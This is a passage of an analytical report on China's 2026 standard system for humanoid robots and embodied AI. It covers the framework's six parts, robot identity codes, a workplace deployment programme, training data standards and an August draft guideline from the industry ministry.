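- Robot Today's *China's Humanoid Robot & Embodied Intelligence Standard System (HEIS 2026)* goes furthest and wrongly claims that the part on safety and ethics "establishes mandatory compliance requirements".

TechNode's "national-level standard framework" was more accurate because it is close to the Chinese. CCTV's headline uses the term 国家级 ("national-level"), which describes the system's scope, whereas a national standard (国家标准) is a legal category. The English phrase "national standard system" can also mean a system made up of national standards.

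The committee's descriptions probably added to the confusion. According to Xinhua, the application standards "govern" the development and operation of robots, and the computing standards regulate how companies train models. The present tense suggests that these standards already exist, when many were only headings in a plan. Humanoid Guide's first article remarked that nobody had published detailed technical specifications, but a plan of this kind doesn't contain any.

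### What was a first, and what was not

Organisers called the framework China's first top-level design for standards across the whole industrial chain and life cycle of humanoid robots and embodied AI. The claim seems right in this narrow sense, since the 2024 guideline for AI standards had only a short entry on embodied AI, and MIIT's proposal for the committee outlined a five-part system for humanoids alone. The main addition in 2026 was a separate part for AI models, data and computing. The committee also put ethics in the same part as safety.

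China's work on humanoid standards began before the framework, which was not its first set. The first national projects were approved ten months earlier, as the Beijing municipal government announced at the time. By the meeting, CESI had led or managed 12 national and sector projects on humanoids and embodied AI, according to SESEC, and had released a benchmark for such systems called EIbench. By August, Xinhua counted more than 100 humanoid standards in development or preliminary research in China and abroad.

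## The six parts of the standard system

The February framework has six parts. "Basic commonality" supplies shared terms and scales, "brain-like and intelligent computing" covers AI models and their data, and "limbs and components" covers the hardware. "Complete machines and systems" deals with whole robots, "applications" with their use in particular settings, and "safety and ethics" with the harm they could do. The full text, with its lower-level headings, does not appear to be public. The best outline is the official summary CCTV reported on the day of the release, which briefly describes each part. The projects of TC08, SC42 and MIIT show what these descriptions mean in practice, although matching the projects to the parts takes some judgement.

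The six parts roughly follow the steps a company would take to build a robot. Engineers agree on terms, develop the software and components, assemble the machine and put it to work. Safety and ethics come last on the list but apply at every stage.

### Basic commonality

Basic commonality covers the standards that all the others rely on, such as definitions, classifications and common scales. Without them, a buyer cannot compare two robots, and two committees may write rules for different things under the same name.

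Two tasks in MIIT's August draft guideline seem to belong here. Xinhua reports that the ministry wants a common method for grading what humanoids can do and rules for defining, coding and recognising a unique identifier for each robot.

The draft also defines a humanoid robot. Yicai's *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026), an editorial in a business newspaper, calls the definition an important contribution to international standards because the world had no precise one. The definition excludes a human-shaped robot that a hidden operator steers all day, because that robot does not carry out complex tasks by itself. But it doesn't specify how human-like the form must be or which tasks count as complex, so other cases are unclear. One of China's deployment programmes counts a robot with arms and a head on a wheeled base as a humanoid, but a stricter reading of the definition might exclude it. Makers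 will need a clear answer once some of the humanoid rules become mandatory.

MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2025), a draft list of new projects from March 2025, used the basic commonality category more broadly. It put three of its five humanoid projects there, covering training grounds, training data and the grading of intelligence. The other two, on joints and hands, were under components. At that time the ministry had no separate category for AI and data in humanoids.

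### Brain-like and intelligent computing

This part covers the AI models in a robot, the data they learn from and the computing they need. CCTV's summary mentions the "large and small brain", the whole life cycle of data, and the chain from training to inference to deployment. According to SESEC, TC08's remit has "key technologies" in the same position, so the committee seems to have narrowed a general category to AI.

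The two brains take their names from anatomy. The Chinese word for the cerebellum, which helps people coordinate their movements, literally means "small brain".

The large brain plans the robot's actions. It receives camera images, a spoken request and a record of earlier steps, and produces a plan or the next step, such as grasping a cup by its handle. It usually contains a large model with general knowledge, for example that cups are more often in kitchens than in bathrooms. A delay of a second or more is acceptable because the cup will normally still be in the same place.

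The small brain turns that step into movement. It reads the angle and speed of each joint, estimates the robot's balance and calculates new motor commands many times a second. If the commands come late, the robot may stumble or crush the cup, so the small brain normally runs on a computer inside the robot. The large brain can run on a remote server if the connection is good enough.

The two brains also fail differently. A robot with a poor large brain may walk smoothly to the wrong room and bring back a vase, while one with a poor small brain may find the right cup but spill the water. Tests of the large brain therefore have to count correct decisions, and tests of the small brain have to measure delay, accuracy and stability. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) present *RoboBench*, a benchmark that evaluates models that handle text and images. It tests only the large brain, so a good score can't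 show whether the robot would spill the water. Some of the team work at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which has a vice-chair on TC08.

China's first national standards for humanoids use a similar division. They have separate documents on perception, planning, motion control and object handling, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The large brain handles planning and the small brain controls motion, while perception and object handling need both.

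The division between brain and cerebellum may not last, and vision-language-action models already work without it. Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) reports that exhibitors presented "brain-cerebellum fusion chips" at the conference in August 2026. Such a chip can still run the two as separate programs. But if a single network does both jobs, there is no signal between them to standardise, and a standard could only specify the network's inputs and outputs and test the result.

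### From recorded data to a working model

To teach a robot to pick up cups, a developer might have a person steer it through the task hundreds of times while it records images, joint angles and grip forces. Software aligns the recordings in time, and workers label the stages, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. The developer then checks the quality of the data, stores it, trains a model with it and perhaps sells a copy to another company. The developer may later have to delete the data, for instance because it shows the inside of someone's home.

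TC08's sector standard on training data covers this data life cycle from collection to destruction, according to *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026), an article on five standards that MIIT published in November. Companies' recordings can differ in subtle ways. One company may measure a joint's angle from a straight arm and another from a bent one. If a developer pools the two sets without converting them, the model will learn that the same number means two different positions.

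Pooling is attractive because robot data is slow to collect. Gao Jiyang of the robot maker Galaxea told China Electronics News that a person spends about 120,000 waking hours in the physical world before age 18. A million hours of robot data would therefore equal the waking experience of about eight people up to that age. The comparison does not show how much data a robot needs, because children and models learn differently.

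The framework explicitly included the data life cycle, but TC08's working groups did not cover all of it. In the interview with Yang, Yin Chengxin said this gap was why the committee planned a data group in July. The group is to write standards for collecting, managing and using data.

Training then turns the data into a working model. A large computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded examples or earn high scores in a simulation. Inference is each later use of the trained model, when the robot feeds in a new image and receives an action. Deployment means installing the model on a particular robot. Engineers may have to shrink it to fit the robot's computer, connect it to the cameras and motors, calibrate it and later update it.

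A model can get worse at each of these steps. It may be accurate on a server but too slow on the robot. Shrinking it may make it less accurate on rare objects, and a model trained to walk in a simulation may have had no training on wet floors. A useful standard could require developers to state which body and sensors they trained the model for and how quickly it must respond.

Much of this chain is the same for any large model. Besides the five projects for humanoids, MIIT's March 2025 list contained 46 general AI projects, including platforms for training large models, software for training and inference on computer clusters, and faster inference on small devices. TC08 can probably reuse some of this work and concentrate on what is particular to robots. One example is its standard on training grounds, which covers the layout, equipment, network and protection of sites where developers can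 collect data, train a model, check it in simulation and then try it on a real robot.

### SC42's projects and the EIbench test suite

SC42, the national AI subcommittee, had nine projects on embodied AI in the list that SESEC published in spring 2026. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the project titles.

| SC42 project | Status in spring 2026 | Closest part of the framework |
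|---|---|---|
| Embodied large model systems | Out for comment | Brain-like and intelligent computing |
| Platforms for generating data | Out for comment | Brain-like and intelligent computing |
| Embodied intelligence systems | Out for comment | Complete machines and systems |
| Data quality | Drafting | Brain-like and intelligent computing |
| Data training grounds | Drafting | Brain-like and intelligent computing |
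| Framework and interfaces for embodied agents | Drafting | Brain-like and intelligent computing |
| Trustworthiness | Drafting | Safety and ethics |
| Evaluation guidelines | Drafting | Basic commonality |
| Grading of intelligence | Cancelled | Basic commonality |

Most of the AI subcommittee's projects concern models and data, and none is about a limb or a particular workplace.

The project on large model systems concerns the large brain most directly. The data quality project could give buyers of training data a way to reject recordings with missing images or wrong labels. An embodied agent is software that chooses actions and calls a robot's functions to carry them out. A common interface could define how the agent commands an arm to move to a certain point and how the arm reports an obstacle. A hospital could then use one scheduling program for robots from several makers. Trustworthiness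 in AI standards usually includes reliability, security and some ability to explain a decision, so the trustworthiness project overlaps with several parts of the framework.

Some subjects appear twice. CESI was also preparing sector standards on embodied systems and on generating data. In November, MIIT approved a sector standard on data generation systems, one of 274 in its *中华人民共和国工业和信息化部公告2026年第30号* (2026). The ministry had included what appears to be the same project in a draft list in March 2025, with a planned duration of 12 months, so approval came about 20 months after the draft list. Jiang Lei's goal of six months per standard looks ambitious by comparison.

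SESEC gives no reason for the cancelled project on grading intelligence. It was probably cancelled because TC08 was to cover the subject. MIIT's March 2025 list already included a humanoid project, and the resulting sector standard came out in November 2026 with levels from L0 to L5. If this is right, the two bodies avoided a duplicate standard in at least one case, which counts slightly against SESEC's view of them as rivals.

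The tasks and scoring of EIbench, CESI's test suite for embodied AI, do not appear to be public. It is therefore unclear whether EIbench tests models, whole robots or both, and whether a high score predicts good performance outside the laboratory.

More is known about the benchmark standard that CAICT led, YD/T 6770—2026. It specifies how to set up the test environment, build a library of tasks, run the tests and calculate the scores, both in simulation and with real robots, according to the Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026). Simulation lets a tester try a robot on thousands of cups cheaply, while real tests reveal problems that simulation misses, such as a slippery handle. Zhu Jie, a vice-president of AgiBot, expects the standard to make different technical approaches comparable. The comparison will work only if most testers use the same tasks, and a robot maker could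 still choose whichever of the CESI and CAICT tests gives the better score.

### Limbs and components

The part on limbs and components covers a humanoid's torso, arms, legs and hands, and the actuation, sensing and communication modules inside them.

The torso usually holds the battery and the main computer, and it transfers loads between the arms and the legs. The arms position the hands. The legs carry the robot's whole weight and absorb a shock at every step, so their joints have to be strong. A dexterous hand instead needs many small joints in very little space.

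Actuation modules produce movement. In many humanoids they are integrated joints, each of which combines a motor, gears, an angle sensor and control electronics in one housing. Sensing modules include cameras, touch sensors and instruments that measure tilt. Communication modules carry signals between these modules and the computer.

TC08's first two component standards, both published in November 2026, are for integrated joints and dexterous hands. The joint standard sets common interfaces, performance indicators and test methods. The hand standard covers design, testing, evaluation and delivery. In its March 2025 list, MIIT named UBTECH, a Xiaomi robotics company and the Beijing innovation centre as the main drafters for joints, and included the China Academy of Industrial Internet among the planned drafters for hands. Cheung took the academy's seat on TC08 as a sign of future encryption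 rules, but the hand standard was the only humanoid project on the list that the academy had joined.

Common interfaces make parts cheaper because engineers have fewer connections to design. With ten makers of hands and 20 makers of robots, there are 200 possible pairs, and each may need its own adapter. With one common interface, each of the 30 companies adapts its product once. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing innovation centre, told Beijing Daily that common interfaces are like universal screw holes on a car, which save a parts maker from having to study every vehicle.

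For a hand to work on a robot, its bolts must fit the wrist and its plug must match. The arm must be able to carry the hand's weight and supply enough current when all the fingers close at once. The hand and the robot must also use the same message format. If one company sends a finger's position as an angle and another as a percentage, a command to close halfway may move the finger to the wrong position.

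Even then, the robot may not work well with its new hand. Its control software is set for the old hand's weight and shape, so a heavier hand can make the arm overshoot until someone enters new values. A grasp that a model learned with five fingers may fail with three. The August draft's plans for open hardware descriptions and compatibility certification, which Yicai mentions, could therefore be as useful as a common plug. A hardware description is a file that control software can read, listing a part's dimensions, weight and limits.

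Xinhua reports that under TC08's life-cycle standard, a service provider that replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the robot's identity code and repeat the tests. Common interfaces will therefore probably help robot makers change suppliers before they help owners such as hospitals replace a robot's hand.

In June 2026 MIIT proposed two more standards of this kind, one on systems that connect humanoids with each other or with other equipment and one on automated battery swapping (Tang, 2026, *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*). Batteries may be the easiest part to make interchangeable, because they don't need the finger control that robot hands do and because a swapping station that serves only one brand has few customers.

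### Complete machines and systems

This part covers whole robots, their system software and the coordination of hardware and software. It is needed because parts that pass their own tests can still fail together. For example, two leg joints may each draw an acceptable current, but if both peak at once, the voltage can drop and the computer may restart. Small delays in the camera, the planner and the motors can also add up, so that the robot steps too late.

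Xinhua reports that reflections and dust disrupt robots' perception in factories, and that continuous operation requires adequate cooling and durable components. Hu Zheqi, who manages a robot company's think tank, told China Electronics News that a prototype that completes an action once may not be able to run for long. A commercial robot must also recover from errors, behave like the others in its batch, be easy to maintain and do each task at a reasonable cost. Tests of a single joint or model cannot establish whether a robot meets these requirements.

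System software includes the operating system, which shares computing time between programs and passes messages between them. It can also bring the robot to a safe stop if a program crashes. The specifications for embodied systems that SC42 and CESI were preparing belong here.

The first national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, also largely belong in this part, although they do not fit entirely into one category. They consist of a general document, four standards on the robot's main functions and one on a simulation platform for testing. How steadily a robot walks depends on the small brain, the joints and the weight of the body, so only a complete robot can pass a walking test.

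### Applications

Application standards cover the development, operation and maintenance of robots in particular settings. They are meant to help buyers judge whether a robot can do the job in their setting.

In June 2026 MIIT proposed one such standard for electrical substations and one for factories that make home appliances. Robots on wheels or tracks already inspect substations, but wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points, Xinhua reports. A humanoid could climb steps and use its arms. The planned substation standard would define terms, set technical requirements under eight headings and describe how to manage the robots throughout their use. Xinhua calls the lack of standards a bottleneck for large-scale use. That may be partly true, since a power company can hardly order a robot without knowing what to ask for, but the robots also have to be capable of the work,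 including climbing steps.

Several appliance makers already use humanoids on their production lines. The proposed standard for this use would define indicators of how well the robots work and a way to evaluate them. The results might also help other industries choose robots. At the same time, MIIT proposed a standard on after-sales service that would apply in any setting.

In the August draft, the ministry emphasizes "structured and semi-structured" industrial environments. In a structured environment, such as a production line, everything has a fixed place. A semi-structured one has some variation, for example boxes arriving at different angles. Homes have far more variation. Companies told China Electronics News that they expect robots to be used first in factories, then in warehouses and commercial services, and later in households because of cost, reliability and safety.

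The main risk in this part comes from the number of possible settings. If each industry writes its own standard, humanoids could end up with hundreds of overlapping documents, as drones have. The substation proposal already includes its own terms, which could easily diverge from the common definitions unless the drafters refer to those definitions.

### Safety and ethics

Safety and ethics apply to the whole life of a robot. Yin told Yang that in July TC08 had presented its progress on a framework for safety standards that combines active and passive safety. Active safety prevents accidents, for example by slowing the robot when a person comes near. Passive safety limits the harm if an accident happens, for example with soft covers on the arms. The committee wants to cover development, training, deployment, operation, maintenance and retirement, and to make responsibility traceable.

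Giving safety its own part makes sense because many dangers arise from interactions between components, which a group writing standards only for joints or only for models might miss. But the safety group depends on the other groups for details, such as how fast a joint can stop.

This part also has the clearest path to binding rules. In December 2026, MIIT opened nine proposed mandatory standards for comment (*关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). They include standards for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, according to Xinhua.

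### The cup-fetching robot in six parts

Beijing Daily explains the national standards using the example of a robot that brings a cup of water to a seated person two metres away. This table uses the same task to test the framework, with the robot working in a hospital.

| Part of the robot or stage of its life | Main part of the framework | Other parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "humanoid", identity code | Basic commonality | Safety and ethics |
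| Recordings of people handling cups | Brain-like and intelligent computing | Safety and ethics |
| Model that plans the errand | Brain-like and intelligent computing | Complete machines and systems |
| Software for walking and grasping | Brain-like and intelligent computing | Limbs and components |
| Knees, hands, cameras, touch sensors | Limbs and components | Brain-like and intelligent computing |
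| Operating system, assembled robot | Complete machines and systems | Limbs and components |
| Errands on the ward | Applications | Safety and ethics |
| Limit on the force of a collision | Safety and ethics | Limbs and components; complete machines and systems |
| Update of the planning model | Brain-like and intelligent computing | Complete machines and systems; safety and ethics |
| Repair with a new hand | Applications | Limbs and components; safety and ethics |
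| Scrapping the robot, deleting its data | Safety and ethics | Brain-like and intelligent computing |

Every item on the list fits somewhere in the system, and almost all of them fit in more than one part. When the robot grasps the cup, a touch sensor in the fingertip measures the force, and the small brain uses the measurement to adjust the grip. The hospital decides whether the robot must handle paper cups as well as mugs, and a safety rule limits the force in case the fingers close on a patient's hand. The same force could therefore concern four working groups. If the sensor standard allowed an error of two newtons but the safety standard was based on an error of one, a robot could comply with both and still squeeze too hard.

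Such overlaps are normal in a classification, and committees can handle them by citing each other's standards. But the boundaries between categories can shift easily. MIIT placed training data under basic commonality in 2025, the framework moved it to brain-like and intelligent computing, and TC08 then planned a separate group for it.

Some stages of a robot's life also don't fit the six parts well, because the framework mostly sorts standards by what a robot consists of and where it works. The Beijing Municipal Government says the life-cycle platform supports development, manufacturing, market approval, sales, maintenance, decommissioning and recycling. A rule about factory quality control, such as one that might have caught Robotera's badly glued motors, has no obvious place in the framework.

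### Questions the scheme leaves open

It is unclear how much of embodied AI the framework covers. Its title includes the whole field, but much of the hardware part does not apply to machines without a torso, legs or hands, such as drones and driverless vehicles. The makers of these machines could use the standards for data and models, and perhaps some for sensors. The title of MIIT's August draft mentions only the humanoid robot industry.

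Liability is a harder problem because an accident can have many possible causes. Suppose that one company supplies the planning model, another builds the robot, and the robot pours hot tea over a patient. The model may have miscalculated the cup's position, or a badly calibrated camera may have sent it a distorted image. An update may have slowed the robot's reactions. A technician may have fitted a heavier hand without changing the settings, or a nurse may have ignored the instructions.

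TC08's chair, Xie Shaofeng, told Xinhua that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. Yu Xiuming, a vice-president of CESI, told the Economic Information Daily that when several parties are involved in an algorithm update or the handling of an accident, their responsibilities are unclear and they may blame each other.

Standards can make this easier to investigate by requiring the robot to log the planner's commands and the body's responses, and requiring companies to record which version of the model was running. Logs show what happened, but who pays depends on the courts, product liability law and the contract between the two companies. The Standardization Law makes a company liable if its product falls short of the standards it declares, but this is little help to the patient if the model and the robot each comply and fail only in combination.

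The life-cycle standard does not clearly settle the matter either. The Economic Information Daily lists the groups the standard is meant to guide: manufacturers, service providers, importers, sellers, users, recyclers and regulators. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not mention model developers, though they may count as service providers. It is also unclear whether a new planning model is a "key part" that requires new tests, although it could change the robot's behaviour more than a new knee joint would.

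The mandatory standard on ethical design that MIIT proposed in December may go further. According to Xinhua, it is meant to cover how responsibility is traced and to set out a management framework for those who develop, produce, operate, supervise and recycle humanoids. A company that supplies only the model could fall under "develop", depending on how the drafters define the term.

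## March to September 2026: identity codes, workplace trials and a draft guideline

Within three months of its February appeal for robot identities, TC08 launched a platform in Beijing for managing humanoids throughout their life cycle, along with a specification that gives every robot a 29-character code. The launch was probably on 22 May 2026, because Ben Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* dates it to a Friday and TechNode (2026) reported it on Monday, 25 May. It is sometimes dated to June because the Beijing Municipal Government published its English account on 10 June.

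### How the identity code works

The code has four segments:

| Characters | Segment | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country code | Place of origin |
| 3–6 | Enterprise code | Manufacturer |
| 7–12 | Product model code | Model and its technical specifications |
| 13–29 | Serial number | The individual robot |

A 29-character code holds little information, so it works mainly as a key to a database. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes the code itself as capturing a robot's software training history and production records, but these can only be stored in the database.

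Under the scheme, the maker of a hospital's cup-fetching robot assigns the robot's code when it leaves the factory, and nobody may change the code afterwards. Because the hospital is in China, the robot must also be on file in a product information system. A technician who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the code and retest the robot. If the maker discovers a defect that many of its robots share, it must recall them. Before recycling, someone must wipe the robot's stored data and cancel all the links to its code, according to Xinhua. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

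These duties come from group standards, which are voluntary. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that TC08 and its partners had so far introduced only group standards, while sector and mandatory national standards were still in development. In June 2026 a maker could therefore ignore the scheme and still sell its robots legally, unless a customer or some other rule required the code. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) nevertheless describes a strict "no code, no market access" rule.

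The scheme instead relied on agreements. Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu, Ningbo and other members of a group of 20 "AI cities" signed up to promote it, as did more than 30 leading robot companies. A city that has signed could choose to buy only robots that have the code, but it is unclear whether any has done so.

### Who has a code and who can read the record

By early June the platform covered more than 100 companies, 200 models and 28,000 robots. Unitree had connected all its machines. The platform reached these totals within days of the launch, so makers had probably registered many existing robots in bulk.

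The number of robots that have joined since is less clear. China Electronics News still put it at 28,000 on 14 August, although Yicai reported that Chinese makers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Either the August figure was out of date or many new robots had no code. Exports may explain part of the gap.

Guangming Daily reports that anyone who comes across a robot in the street can scan its code with a phone to see the manufacturer, model and production date. It is unclear who can read the rest of the record, how long the platform keeps it, and whether robots send data to the platform automatically. Regulators almost certainly have some access, because the Beijing government describes the platform as a technical tool for more precise regulation.

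The Next Web describes a live record that tracks joint wear, battery condition, precision of movement and where a robot works. The main Chinese accounts of the launch mention none of these measurements. The Next Web also wrongly credits the platform to an innovation centre in Hubei province. That centre was preparing its own pilot with a 29-character code, as humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot* describes, so The Next Web may have confused the two projects.

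### The case for traceability, and the concerns

The code is most clearly useful for recalls. When Robotera discovered its badly glued motors, for example, it needed to know which other robots might have the same fault. A unique code makes this a simple search, provided the company also records which motors went into which robot.

Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chair, wants data that show whether a user's mistake or a defect caused an accident, but an identity code alone doesn't provide them. Investigators can use the code to find out which robot hit a patient and who made it, but they also need a log of what the robot did in the seconds before. TC08 also wants to build an accident database, Yin Chengxin of its secretariat told Yang. With codes and logs, the database could show whether one model causes more injuries than others.

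Some of the other arguments are weaker. Guangming Daily mentions a humanoid that reportedly startled passers-by in Macau in March before police took it away. A scan would have identified the maker, but the police would have wanted to know the owner or operator. Guangming Daily also suggests that one company's robot may be unable to operate in another's environment because makers use different coding systems. A common serial number would do little about this, since the obstacle is usually incompatible software and interfaces.

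The Next Web raises the main concern about surveillance, describing the scheme as the latest case of the Chinese state wanting to know how AI is used and noting that neither the United States nor the European Union registers individual robots. How serious this is depends on what data the platform collects. A register of makers and models is about as intrusive as the chassis number on a car, far less so than a continuous record from a robot in someone's home, which could show when people are there and what they do. There is no good evidence yet that the platform collects anything of this kind. But the committee's next standards are to include electronic geofencing, which limits where a robot may go and normally requires the robot to determine its location. Rules on who may see that location would then matter more than the identity code.

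Makers have to submit detailed technical data for every robot, according to The Next Web. No estimate of the cost appears to be public. A large maker can automate the work, while a start-up that builds 20 robots has to set up the same process for far fewer sales. The rule on authorised repairs could also keep out independent workshops. But a robot with a good maintenance record may be easier to insure or sell second-hand.

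### A different code for all robots

On 6 November MIIT published draft interim measures for a wider scheme that would give every robot a code, including industrial and service robots. The draft was open for comment until 5 December. IT Home's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) reports that makers would have to follow GB/T 48541-2026, a recommended national standard. The measures would in effect make the standard binding by citing it.

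The new code differs from TC08's. It consists of a manufacturer code, a product description, a serial number and a segment for "other" information, with no separate country segment. It also comes from a different committee, the national one for robots. Unless MIIT lets makers convert the existing codes, at least 28,000 humanoids could end up with two identity codes. A mandatory standard for humanoid identity codes, which the ministry proposed in December, could resolve the conflict.

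### The June deployment programme

On 9 June, MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by the central government, announced a programme to train and test robots in real workplaces. They wanted humanoids and similar products in regular use in a range of representative settings by the end of 2026, and more than 100 valuable applications.

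The best-known target, as Xinhua reports it, is for the programme to help create the capacity for deployment on a scale of 10,000 units. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) takes 10,000 as the number of humanoids in use by December, but an industry could have the capacity to deploy that many with far fewer at work.

The programme's quotas also suggest a smaller number. Three cities and seven provinces must each choose at least 20 sites, and each participating state company at least ten, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. The sample entry in the official planning form lists ten robots at one site. At that size, the minimum 200 city and provincial sites would have 2,000 robots. The state companies would add more, but reaching 10,000 would take about 1,000 such sites or many more robots at each.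 The form's totals also include four-legged robots, so 10,000 deployed units might not all be humanoids.

At each site, the organisation that will use the robots forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider and with suppliers of models and parts. The user opens its workplace and supplies data about the work. The members agree on measurable goals and settle in advance who will own the resulting technology. The consortia are meant to bring robot makers and users together. An engineer at the robot company EngineAI told the overseas edition of People's Daily, in *开启中国机器人的“作业模式”* (2026), that makers had not understood the workplaces and users had not understood the technology.

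The user or an outside body then measures how often the robot succeeds, how safe and reliable it is, and whether it makes economic sense. If the results are good, the province or state company introduces the robot at similar sites. Letting users test their own projects is a weakness, because everyone involved has a reason to report success. MIIT and SASAC have promised to favour successful regions and companies in later policies, standards and projects.

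Participants in the programme are also to manage robots' identities with reference to the life-cycle specification, and to improve collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and "black boxes". A black box continuously records data such as joint forces, motor temperatures and commands, so it could provide evidence that an identity code does not. The notice also encourages leasing, payment by use and trials of robot insurance. Insurers would have good reason to ask for both the code and the log before paying a claim, which could spread the voluntary identity scheme faster than the notice does.

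MIIT's science and technology department said in *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026) that shared training sites would prevent duplication and lower the cost of trial and error. In August, however, CAICT and the Shanghai innovation centre reported in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026) that many purpose-built training grounds set similar tasks, produced limited data and had no sustainable business model. Real workplaces should provide more varied data, and they have a use for the robot's work. The planning form also counts nearly identical projects as one, which makes it harder to meet a quota with near-copies.

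The programme's work plans were due on 30 June and its final reports on 30 November. Shao Hao, who directs the robotics lab of the smartphone maker Vivo, said in *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) that six months is not long, but that a concentrated effort could help the industry agree on workable technology sooner. That seems reasonable for a factory task that a company has already tried, but less so for hospitals or disaster rescue, which are also on the programme's list.

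### The sample task: plugging in test connectors

The planning form's sample entry shows what the two bodies regard as a good application. Before a battery pack leaves the factory, a worker plugs in and later unplugs test connectors that carry several hundred volts. The worker risks an electric arc, and fatigue or inattention can affect the quality of the work. Conventional automation is difficult because the factory makes many types of battery in small batches.

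| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Recognising sockets, cables and plugs | At least 98% correct |
| Position of the plug | Within 0.5 mm |
| Angle of the plug | Within 0.5 degrees |
| Time per operation | At most 15 seconds |
| Successful operations | At least 99% |

The task is realistic. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, a humanoid called Xiaomo began final battery-pack testing at one of the battery maker CATL's plants in December 2025.

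At 15 seconds per operation, a robot makes 240 attempts an hour, so with a 99% success rate it could fail about once every 25 minutes. With ten robots, the factory would have a failure about every two and a half minutes. If a person has to step in each time, someone still has to work near the high voltage, although much less often than before. The target therefore makes most sense if the robot can notice a failure and try again safely. The form doesn't specify whether a successful second attempt counts as a success.

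It is also unclear how the recognition target relates to the success rate. If every recognition error caused a failure, a robot with 98% recognition could not succeed 99% of the time. Either the robot can correct some errors, for example by looking again from another angle, or the two rates measure different things. A factory and a robot maker can agree between themselves on what the rates mean, but a standard would have to define them for everyone.

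Testing the target takes about 75 minutes, at 15 seconds per attempt. If a robot completes 299 independent attempts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 99%. But the result applies only to the connectors, lighting and cable positions in the test. This matters because the humanoid was chosen to handle variety, and a robot that has practised on one type of plug may do much worse on another.

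### Standards for substations and appliance factories

Later in June, MIIT proposed sector standards for workplaces of this kind, specifically electrical substations and home appliance factories. According to Xinhua, substation operators are afraid to use humanoids, unable to use them or unhappy with how they work, and the substation standards are meant to change this.

The case for humanoids there rests on the roughly 30% of inspection points that wheeled robots supposedly can't reach. Neither Xinhua nor Tang explains how this figure was measured or whether it applies to all substations. Even if it is right, it mainly supports using robots with legs, and four-legged robots can climb steps too. A fixed camera may be enough where the task is only to read a dial. The case for humanoids is stronger where the robot must also open a cabinet or turn a switch. The state grid company seems to want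 a mixture. The Next Web reports that it plans to deploy 8,500 robots, including humanoids and robot dogs.

The appliance standard is closer to the battery example, because it is about measuring how well robots work. It is unclear whether it will also set minimum values. The programme's trials were due to finish in November, when the two standards would normally still be in development, so the drafters could base any thresholds on what robots achieved in real factories. They would need data on failures as well as successes, but participants have little incentive to publish their failures.

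### The July meeting in Shaoxing

TC08 held its 2026 plenary in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, during a "Standards Week" from 14 to 17 July. Vice-Minister Ke Jixin told members that robot makers were moving from single prototypes and stage shows to batch deliveries, which required closer coordination of development, production, testing and safety. Ke also insisted that standards be put into practice (Ma, 2026, *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*).

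The main organisational result was a seventh working group, on data. Yin told Yang in August that the committee had planned the group during the week, but Ma reports that the committee officially established it there. NavInfo, a company with a background in data for intelligent driving, soon became the group's leader, and its chief executive, Cheng Peng, heads the group, according to Internet Info Agency's *NavInfo Leads Development of Humanoid Robot Data Standards* (2026).

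NavInfo has relevant experience, since car makers also have to record, label and protect large amounts of sensor data. It also sells equipment for collecting robot data and services for complying with data rules, so a demanding standard could increase its sales, especially if the required formats resembled its own. Companies often lead standards work in their own industries, and they usually know the subject best. The other members will still need to check whether each requirement helps the people who use the data.

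At the same event, Wang He, the founder of the robot company Galbot, argued for a single foundation model that combines the "brain" and "cerebellum". If he is right about where the technology is going, the committee will have to standardise data for models that learn planning and movement together. A separate data group would then be more useful, because its work would not depend on how each maker divides planning from movement.

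Yin also told Yang that, to keep up with such changes, the committee hopes to begin research on a standard while companies are still developing the product, and to have them apply the standard once mass production starts. It plans to offer smaller firms test templates and other tools, as well as training with worked examples. Starting the research early could save time, but it gives the most influence to the companies that take part.

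### The August draft guideline

On 24 August, MIIT's science and technology department released a draft Guideline for Building the National Humanoid Robot Industry Standard System (2026 Edition) and accepted comments until 23 September. The department based the draft on a national outline for standardisation and on its own 2023 opinions on humanoids, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國擬定人形機器人百項國標並公開徵求意見* (2026).

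The draft defines a humanoid by its human-like form and its ability to do complex tasks by itself, and does not mention legs. Jiang describes the identity platform as a scheme for bipedal robots, so a wheeled model might fall under the draft but not the platform.

The February framework and the August draft have much in common, as eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028* also notes:

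| | February framework | August draft guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Published by | TC08 | MIIT |
| Subject | Humanoid robots and embodied AI | The humanoid robot industry |
| Structure | Six parts | The same six parts |
| Planned standards | An initial list of 52 | At least 100 key standards by 2028 |
| Target for companies | None reported | More than 200 promoting and implementing standards by 2028 |
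| Status | Released by the committee | Draft; comments closed on 23 September |

The target of 100 standards is ambitious. If none existed yet, committees would have to finish between three and four a month from September 2026 to the end of 2028. The Hong Kong China News Agency calls them national standards in its headline, but the draft text it quotes refers only to "key standards", which could include sector standards. The ministry can issue sector standards without SAC. A numerical target also gives committees a reason to split one subject into several standards.

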